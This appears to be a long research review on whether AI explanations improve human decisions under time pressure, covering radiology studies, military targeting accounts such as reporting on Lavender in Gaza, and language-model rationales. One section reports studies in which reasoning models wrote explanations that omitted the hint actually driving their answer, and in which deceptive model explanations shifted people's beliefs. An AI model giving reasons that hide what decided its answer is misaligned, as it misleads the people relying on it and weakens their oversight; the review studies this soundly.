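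Similar cases may be more useful for testing the advice than for justifying it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), the system retrieves images with a given diagnosis, and the doctor judges whether they resemble the patient's X-ray. This check works only if the system finds suitable images and the doctor can relate them to the patient's X-ray. Clinicians were more accurate when they used this method, particularly radiologists who were unsure of their diagnosis.

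This approach fits the maze experiments, where explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easy to check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reached a similar conclusion using 24 recommendations about fluid around the lungs, 18 right and 6 wrong. Explanations that readers could compare with the X-ray encouraged them to look back at it. However, the wrong advice always came with the same X-rays, so those images may simply have been harder to read.

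An explanation may also make only some errors easy to spot. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists assessing how far a cancer had spread. One explanation let them verify individual tumours but did not show how the system had combined these into an overall stage. The explanation they trusted most followed clinical reasoning more closely but took more mental effort. A doctor with only a minute might verify the individual tumours and still miss an error in the overall stage.

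### When radiologists cannot question the advice

In experiments, researchers usually show doctors the AI's advice and ask for a decision, but doctors in a working hospital can also ignore the advice. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of patients' bones. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

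Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They worked to relate the results to their own knowledge, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI. For example, if the software marks a spot that a radiologist has dismissed as a blood vessel, she can follow it through the neighbouring slices of the scan and consider whether it might be a tumour. The other two departments did not develop such habits, and the AI's results did not become part of their decisions. Copenhagen's dispatchers also made little use of an alert that gave no reasons.

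The fieldwork supports part of the case for explanations, because the missing reasons created doubt and the advice was wasted in two departments. It also shows that experts can sometimes make up for a missing explanation by examining the evidence themselves, but this takes time that a surgeon with a bleeding patient does not have. The departments also used different tools for different tasks, so their habits may not fully explain the contrast between them. Re-examining a marked spot is easier than working out the basis for a single bone age number.

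### What the favourable reviews count

Ud Din and colleagues' count is more encouraging than the experiments above. They found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated medical-imaging AI that gave explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit, 6 mixed results, 4 no effect and 1 harm.

However, the count does not separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction. The 23 positive studies include the one with the neurosurgeons, for which the review cites the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the prediction alone produced nearly all of it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* gives a less favourable count. Explanations improved performance in 5 of the 13 studies that measured it, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

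Ud Din and colleagues also found that studies seldom tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Only 6 of the 51 explicitly examined whether explanations made clinicians safer, for example by including deliberately wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect. A good result is much easier to obtain when all the advice is correct, because explanations that simply make people agree more with the AI will also make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement in its title, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice.

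In the two studies with positive safety results, the explanations encouraged doctors to compare possibilities. One study presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, much like Miller's evaluative AI, and the other showed similar cases instead of a heat map. They involved only 10 and 16 clinicians. The largest study supporting the review's preference for this kind of explanation had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the study measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than the quality of medical decisions. About two-thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

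Ud Din and colleagues recorded each study's type of scan, number of clinicians and kind of case, but not whether the clinicians had a deadline, so their review doesn't show how many studies imposed a realistic time limit. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several studies that measured completion time, but measuring time does not put participants under time pressure. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes one exception, in which clinicians working under realistic time constraints often reported difficulty interpreting explanations of breast cancer predictions.

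Studies in working clinics would include real deadlines, but only four of the 51 took place there. One was in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, where 45 physicians saw heat maps of likely pneumonia on chest X-rays. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Carlile and colleagues (2020), who ran the deployment, were more positive because physicians said in 20% of survey responses that the system had affected a decision. Neither account shows what the heat maps added, because the system included them from the start.

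The evidence on trust is just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. Clear, short and relevant explanations tended to increase trust, while complex or contradictory ones could reduce it.

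In one study in that review, doctors and pharmacists prescribing chemotherapy were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In a related study, participants sometimes skipped explanations because reading them delayed the decision or because they seemed redundant or too complex. Others read them only to confirm what they already thought. This may be worse than skipping them, because it takes time and may make a doctor more confident in a mistake.

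### Who benefits from an explanation

Explanations may help doctors most when they lack specialist training. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), in which 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists reviewed X-rays with AI advice. Marks on the image made the first group more accurate but did not significantly help the radiologists. The p-values, 0.042 and 0.12, were close to the significance threshold on either side, so they are weak evidence that the groups differ. In the study of corneal infections, novices also gained more from the AI's help than experts did.

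Inexperienced doctors may also save more time. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics overall took about as long with an AI system that explained its recommendations as without it. Those with up to five years' experience were about 32% faster with it, but the researchers call this only a potential trend. The study compared the system with using no AI, so the explanations may not be what saved time.

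Specialists sometimes gain more than novices, however. Radiologists benefited particularly from the retrieved X-rays in *2-Factor Retrieval*, and Ud Din and colleagues report that specialists also gained most in the study that replaced heat maps with similar cases. A plausible reason is that a mark on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, which a radiologist may already know, while similar images help only a doctor who can see which similarities matter.

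Expertise can also protect a doctor from a convincing explanation of wrong advice, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment on skin diseases. This protection has limits, since the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' survey still misled practising clinicians.

In an emergency, a novice could gain the most from a mark that shows her where to look, but she is less able than a specialist to tell when the mark is in the wrong place. The specialist may have recognised the problem before the explanation appears. A display designed to suit one of them may therefore slow or mislead the other.

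In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units discussed alerts that predict a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers concluded that explanations matter most when staff first use a system and less once they have seen it perform well, and that junior staff need them more than senior staff do. Only two of the fourteen raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, while six mentioned the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision. An experienced nurse may therefore still want an explanation for an unusual patient.

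Twelve participants said an alert should prompt staff to review the patient and consider its explanation alongside everything else they know. The Copenhagen dispatchers similarly had to ask again about breathing, but they had minutes to act rather than hours. Ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, rather than routine facts such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Seven asked for explanations that were simple, short or optional, and one senior nurse wondered, "do you want the explanation?"

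The interviews provide little evidence about what staff would do with wrong advice. Both example alerts correctly predicted that the patient would deteriorate, and only the quality of the explanations varied. Participants could therefore easily say that a poor explanation would not bother them as long as the prediction was accurate, but on a ward they would not know whether it was accurate until later.

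### Explanations on request

If some doctors need an explanation and others don't, a system could show it only when a doctor presses a button. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tried this in simulated medical triage, in which people decide which casualties to treat first. They assigned 263 civilians with no medical training to see explanations of the AI's choices by default, only after pressing a button, or not at all. The AI's choice sometimes matched the participant's and sometimes differed.

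Agreement with the AI increased trust more clearly than explanations did. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high, a statistically significant difference. Without any explanation, the odds were 0.64 times as high, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Explanations had the greatest effect when the participant already agreed with the AI, so Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it.

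That is the opposite of what would help catch mistakes, since a doctor most needs help when she and the system disagree. But the experiment could not measure overreliance, because it used dilemmas on which trusted experts disagree, so it was unclear whether the AI's choice deserved trust. The participants also had no medical knowledge to compare with the explanations. An emergency physician might press the button mainly when a recommendation surprised her, much as the intensive-care doctors looked longer at the screen when a dose was unsafe. But as with the optional display for unmanned vehicles, deciding whether to press it would take some of her time.

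## Soldiers deciding on strikes recommended by an AI

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. The soldiers distrusted the AI more than many scholars had expected, and explanations reduced that distrust. Reducing distrust is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations are trustworthy, and research on AI-recommended strikes, like the triage experiment, can leave that unclear.

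### Soldiers who preferred human advice

Legal and ethical scholars often assume that soldiers will defer to an AI's targeting recommendations, a tendency called automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points to an opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which makes people reluctant to rely on a machine for high-risk decisions. To see which tendency was stronger, the researchers asked participants whether they would approve strikes, giving some of them intelligence from an AI and others intelligence from human intelligence officers.

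Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. The difference disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, the second experiment added three points of source data to the strike scenarios. These data are evidence about the target rather than about the model's internals, so the result may not hold for explanations such as heat maps.

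The difference could have disappeared because participants approved more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the officers'. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice, but equal approval rates alone do not show that participants thought more carefully. If only the second experiment included the source data, other differences between the experiments could also have contributed to the change.

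The commenter adds that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. The commenter also links participants' certainty about their decisions to how well they understood technology. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports whether explanations made participants more certain.

### Whether less distrust means better decisions

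Suppose an AI recommends 100 strikes, 80 on militants and 20 on civilians it has mistaken for militants. These invented numbers show two ways in which explanations could raise approval by the same amount:

| | Strikes on militants approved | Strikes on civilians approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Explanation that helps soldiers spot mistakes | 66 | 4 | 70 |
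| Explanation that only persuades | 56 | 14 | 70 |

If soldiers approved 70 strikes on the advice of human officers, either explanation would remove the difference between human and AI advice, but one would spare four civilian targets and the other would add six. Researchers need to know which recommendations were right to distinguish between the two, and neither the abstract nor the essay describes how accurate the AI was. Neither mentions a time limit, so the study is weak evidence about hurried decisions.

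Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias. But the study measured how much soldiers distrusted the AI relative to human officers, and soldiers can approve fewer strikes on an AI's advice than on an officer's and still approve too many. In the first row of the table, they distrust the AI and still approve eight strikes on civilians.

Underreliance is also harder to define here than in medicine. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A soldier who rejects a strike on a correctly identified militant has not necessarily made a mistake. The strike may also be unlawful, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

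A soldier who believes that an AI makes more mistakes than an intelligence officer could sensibly be most wary of it when many civilians are at risk, because that is when a mistake would kill the most people. If the two are equally reliable, the soldier should be just as wary of the officer. Some people may ignore an AI entirely. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and then questioned the common assumption that people always give an AI's data some consideration.

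### Cadets with ten seconds or less

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each picture of an aircraft showed their own side's plane or the enemy's, by checking the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave a recommendation, and they could change their answer. The recommendations were equally likely to be right or wrong, and none came with an explanation.

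Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier pictures with AI advice:

| Share of all these rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row understates overreliance because it includes rounds in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, cadets still overrelied much less than the public (an estimated 8.3% versus 18.2%).

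Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as algorithm aversion, but it probably overstates how much good advice people rejected. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice would have been right in around 258 of these, and the researchers count 229 rejections. Cadets would then have rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, although they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Many of these "rejections" must therefore come from cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

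The cadets did not share the Israeli soldiers' preference for human advice. They changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups may have differed because the aircraft task involved no civilians, while the Israeli soldiers were most averse to the AI when civilians were at risk.

Cadets responded more to a sentence about testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was said to be still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. A description like this takes little time to read, and an army could give it to soldiers before a mission. But both advisers in the experiment were wrong equally often, so paying attention to the description could not make anyone more accurate.

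Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to follow wrong advice, but they acknowledge that the study can't prove this. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Everyone also answered before seeing the advice, which reduces overreliance, so soldiers who see an AI's recommendation first might do worse.

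### Reports of twenty-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said personnel normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone.

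Abraham shared the testimony of six intelligence officers with the Guardian. The newspaper's article, *'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 targets. One officer quoted in it described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human".

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

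Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that found vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. But the investigation also quotes a soldier who said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, and another source who said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The investigation therefore casts doubt on 20 seconds as a normal decision time, but not on the claim that some checks were minimal.

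Checking that a target is male can reveal that the system marked a woman by mistake, but not that it marked a man with no connection to Hamas. Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, and this check would catch few of them.

These reports may be consistent with the finding that Israeli soldiers distrust AI. A soldier may prefer human advice in an experiment and still approve an AI's targets quickly when superiors have approved the system and expect results. Kahn and colleagues similarly describe procedures that call for too much trust in an algorithm as an organisational failure, not automation bias in individual soldiers.

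According to The Washington Post, analysts could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it. If this and the account of 20-second approvals are both accurate, the analysts lacked the time or the instructions to use that information. The Post also reported that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person, a basic fact that would have taken a second to read.

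### Learning to predict a system instead of reading its reasons

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) argues that explanations help the people who design and repair military AI more than the people who use it in combat. A designer who learns that a system mistook a shadow for a tank can correct the fault before the next mission, but a soldier has less time and cannot retrain the system.

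Wood warns that a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the mistake, while a long one may take too much time and require training in computer science. An explanation can also look convincing but reveal nothing. Wood describes an image-recognition system that produced two heat maps for the same picture of a dog. One map highlighted the evidence that the picture showed a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it showed a flute, and the two maps were very similar.

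Explanations could also give an army false assurance. Wood worries that commanders might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system safely. They might then move soldiers between systems without teaching them how each one tends to fail.

Wood argues that soldiers most need to be able to predict what a system will do. He compares them with handlers of military dogs. A handler can't read a dog's mind but learns through long experience when it will and won't behave well. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do but be worse at predicting what that particular dog will do. Airline pilots also rely on training instead of explanations when they follow collision warnings.

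The comparison with dog handlers works less well for targeting, because a handler soon sees whether the dog has found a bomb, while an analyst who approves a strike may never learn whether the person killed was a militant. The analyst could therefore become familiar with a system without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Training on past cases with known answers could help if those cases resembled the ones the analyst would face.

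Predicting a system's overall behaviour is also different from judging one recommendation. An experienced analyst may know that a system is wrong in one case out of ten, and when errors are common, but she still has to decide about the person on her screen. Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid attacking the wrong people. Such settings would make errors less common but would not show her which recommendations were wrong.

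In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Accounts of the cause conflict, which makes it hard to draw lessons from this one disaster. Wood attributes it partly to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and argues that better communication, rather than explanations, would have prevented it. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. If they are right, a clear reason for the identification might have helped, provided the crew had time to take it in.

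### Reasons that soldiers need to obey the law

Wood notes that both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of AI weapons. The legal case for giving soldiers the AI's reasons starts from their duties to distinguish combatants from civilians, treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, take precautions, and avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. A soldier who sees only a name and a score has little basis for the judgments these duties require.

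An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that officers who approve targets recommended by an AI are not verifying anything, because they "cannot inspect" the premises of the recommendation. In its 2020 principles for AI, the Department of Defense promises traceability and human judgment, but the article objects that the principles don't explain what happens when these commitments conflict with the pace of operations. AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). That rate of one target every 86 seconds shows how much verification such a campaign requires, though not how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams can work at once.

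The legal argument is a stronger reason to show soldiers evidence about the target than to show them model internals. According to The Washington Post's sources, a person's Lavender score could rise because he belonged to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. An analyst who saw that a man's score came mainly from changes of address could ask whether he had moved to escape the bombing. Knowing how many points the system adds for each move would help her much less. The one-line reasons in the convoy experiments helped in the same way, by showing people which fact to check.

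Wood's argument is strongest against explanations of how a model works, and it doesn't rule out evidence of this kind. Such evidence also gives personnel information that training can't. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training so that personnel understand a system's capabilities and limitations. An analyst with that training would know that Lavender might overrate changes of address, and from the evidence she could see that it had probably done so in this case.

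### When there is too little time to check

Even useful evidence won't help a soldier who has no time to follow it up. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a shortage of time can erode human control even when a person approves every decision. A person approves strikes partly to catch the system's failures, and her approval is a formality if she doesn't have time to do that.

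In nuclear early warning, time is short because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Amoroso and colleagues argue that leaders would need extra time to make sure an AI's warning was not a rare but catastrophic error, and still more to understand the system's reasons. These checks could use up the time that some people hope AI will save by detecting launches faster. If AI detected a launch four minutes sooner but checking its output took an extra six, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

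In Gaza, according to Amoroso and colleagues, military commanders created the shortage of time. They cite Abraham's reporting that the military went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that personnel felt judged by how many targets they generated. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 people would take roughly 3,080 hours, or 31 hours each for 100 analysts. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. On these figures, the military could have spent more than 20 seconds on most people on the list, although some targets must be struck quickly or not at all, and even five minutes may be too short to establish who somebody is.

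Amoroso and colleagues want armies to extend the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons to systems that only give advice. The Red Cross holds that people must be able to assess whether a weapon's operation is limited to legitimate targets and intervene if necessary. People using an advisory system would need to be able to judge whether its conclusions were true, weigh its recommendations and estimate the likely effects of acting on them.

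To make this possible, they recommend designing systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and leave out irrelevant information, and training soldiers to be sceptical of the AI's advice. Slowing down is impossible when a missile is minutes away. Where commanders created the time pressure, they can remove it, but they would have to accept fewer strikes a day and stop judging analysts by the number of targets they approve.

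## Language models that give written reasons for their advice

An analyst judging a strike needs a few facts she can check, such as a man's changes of address, but a recommender built on a language model can give her paragraphs instead. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of text, and they can produce reasons for any recommendation in seconds at almost no cost. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that the recommendation and the reasons come from the same process of predicting likely words. The reasons can therefore be relevant and well written without describing what led to the recommendation.

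### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model's reasons are faithful if they match what caused its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

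Those models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a current medical system. But the results show that a model can write out its reasoning at length without mentioning what decided its answer.

A user may see the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, a summary of that reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies the false trust that all three can create. It cites evidence that even the original reasoning does not faithfully represent the model's computations. A summary of that reasoning may be no more faithful.

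Unfaithful reasons can mislead a doctor by what they leave out, even when they are true facts about the patient. Suppose the model recommended a transfusion mainly because a note in a child's record said a paramedic favoured one. If the explanation mentions only the child's falling blood pressure, the doctor may think the paramedic and the AI reached the same view independently, when the AI relied mainly on the paramedic's opinion.

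### Fluent writing as a sign of competence

People often have good grounds to trust a colleague who explains a recommendation well, because it is hard to give detailed, convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis. How much the reasons should count depends on how often right and wrong advice come with convincing ones:

odds that the advice is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing reasons, if right) / P(convincing reasons, if wrong)

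Suppose a colleague makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. She gives convincing reasons for 80% of the right ones (64) but only 30% of the wrong ones (6), so a recommendation with convincing reasons has a 91% chance of being right (64 out of 70). Now suppose a language model is also right 80% of the time but gives convincing reasons for 90% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. A recommendation with convincing reasons then still has an 80% chance of being right.

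A doctor who reads the model's explanation as if a colleague had written it will think the advice is 91% likely to be right, even though the explanation gives her no evidence about whether it is.

These numbers are invented, but Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students suggests that the ratio can be close to 1, because they attributed their results to reasons that were equally persuasive for right and wrong advice. The ratio may even be lower. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. But a recommender that makes an ordinary mistake may be less persuasive than one producing deceptive text.

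In an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that the researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of help tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). A gap of 21 percentage points would matter a great deal if it were real, but the evidence for it is weak. The revised paper concludes that no single kind of help works for every task.

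### Screening proposals for an MIT competition

Researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested written reasons with people screening real proposals. The proposals were 48 submissions to the 2024 global health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds yearly competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. The 228 screeners decided which submissions met the minimum standard for the next round. Seventy-two of them counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it.

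GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or fail each submission. Each participant worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. A separate panel of four experts provided the benchmark.

| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matched the AI's | 54% | About 75% | About 75% |
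| Overruled the AI when it wrongly rejected a good submission | – | About 80% | About 40% |

The first row comes from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the research by the consultancy Okoone. People who never saw the AI's verdict still matched it 54% of the time, so seeing it raised agreement by about 21 percentage points. The second row comes from Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, who gave the figures in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast interview. By his figures, people followed about 20% of these wrong rejections when the AI gave no rationale and about 60% when it gave one.

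The rationale could triple overreliance on wrong rejections without changing overall agreement because those cases were only part of the total. Someone who measured only overall agreement would have concluded that the rationale made no difference. But Ayoubi's round numbers cover only submissions that the panel rated highly and the AI recommended rejecting, and they would be imprecise if there were few such cases.

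Accounts of this research differ on whether people made better decisions with AI advice that included a rationale than with no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions and reported that AI advice improved on human judgment alone, with or without a rationale. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the latest version of the research finds an improvement only for recommendations without a rationale. In both versions, adding a rationale to the advice did not improve decisions.

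The rationales also changed which mistakes people made. Okoone reports that when the AI recommended rejection, a rationale led people to pass fewer weak submissions (false positives) but reject substantially more good ones (false negatives). This is a poor trade-off in the first round of a competition, because weak proposals can be removed in later rounds but good ones that have been rejected are lost. The researchers suggest the same strictness could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where a needless investigation may cost less than a missed problem.

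### Why the rationales worked on matters of opinion

The screeners used objective criteria, which concern facts, and subjective ones, which call for personal judgment. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without one. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria.

A screener can check a factual claim, such as that a team has not built a prototype, against the submission, but she has nothing comparable to check when the rationale is that an idea lacks originality. Similarly, a line through a wall proved the AI wrong in the mazes, while the highlighted words in the ambiguous biographies did not show whether it was right. However, following advice more often on a matter of opinion is not necessarily overreliance, since the screener's first opinion may have been no better.

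Lane and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria, perhaps because they took coherent writing as a sign of good judgment. A single model wrote all the reasons, so their consistency is less reassuring than it would be if a separate reviewer had assessed each criterion.

Experts and other screeners responded similarly. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that expertise protects people from bad explanations, because the researchers defined expertise by a connection to MIT Solve, and someone who sponsors a competition may know little about, for example, maternal health in rural clinics.

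Mouse tracking showed that when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if it had given them a written rationale. Reading the rationale closely may have helped them find flaws. Or they may have disagreed from the start and clicked to find evidence for their view, as Lane and colleagues also suggest. The extra clicks took time that someone making an urgent decision might not have.

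### Plausible descriptions of a skin lesion

Even a description of something visible can be hard to check. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) gives figures from a Nature Medicine study, apparently the published version of the skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues. Lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. They received an AI's prediction alone, the prediction with a written explanation from a language model, or example images of similar conditions.

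Written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Explanations also often made them more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

The explanations often relied on features that were unclear in the photograph. Someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again and see one, because few borders are perfectly smooth. Even this careful check doesn't test the explanation unless the person knows how irregular a border has to be before it matters, as a doctor who has seen hundreds of harmless moles does.

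The doctors were better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgment, but adding written reasons to the predictions did not detectably improve their accuracy. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explained predictions and by 25.8% with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The predictions may therefore account for most of the benefit that experienced doctors appeared to get from a language model's explanations in earlier research.

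The explanations made the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a dermatologist, but it is less useful in an emergency that leaves no time for either.

### Showing the reasoning steps or marking the doubtful parts

A designer could show a language model's work in steps, since a single polished paragraph may hide its weak points. A study by He and colleagues tested this with the multistep workflow that a language model followed to reach a decision. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that seeing the steps helped people think more critically but also overloaded them, and that they did not perform better together with the AI. A person can suspect that one of the steps is wrong but lack the time or knowledge to find out which.

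Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking the doubtful parts would help. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, four of them right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same text, but its uncertainty appeared in different forms:

| Uncertainty shown for | What people saw | Effect compared with showing none |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | One bar showing a percentage | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the AI |
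| Each reasoning step | A diagram of linked claims, each with a percentage | The same, and fewer web searches and visits to the links provided |
| Each word | Red shading, darker for more doubtful words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the formats reliably made people more accurate, possibly because the questions were so hard. The most detailed format made people agree more with an AI that was wrong half the time, when a warning should make them agree less.

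The way the researchers calculated the shading may help explain why it was a poor guide to mistakes. A language model often builds a word from several pieces and assigns each one a probability. The shading used:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log-probability of its pieces)

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average log-probability is about −0.34 and the uncertainty is about 29%. This percentage reflects how likely the model was to choose that word, not whether the statement is true. If the model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the phrase it writes could be shaded dark red even though both mean the same thing. A common misconception could appear unshaded, and readers might assume it had been confirmed.

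The other percentages had a different weakness because the model had to estimate its own uncertainty in words, and language models are often overconfident even when wrong. People who saw a percentage beside each step searched the web less, perhaps because the diagram made it look as if somebody had already done the checking. Greater transparency seemed to have a similar effect in the unmanned-vehicle experiment with the calculator.

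A doctor with one minute to decide can't search the web anyway, so she would lose little if a diagram discouraged her from searching. Losing confidence in her own answer could do more damage, particularly if her first judgment was right and the system wrongly cast doubt on it.

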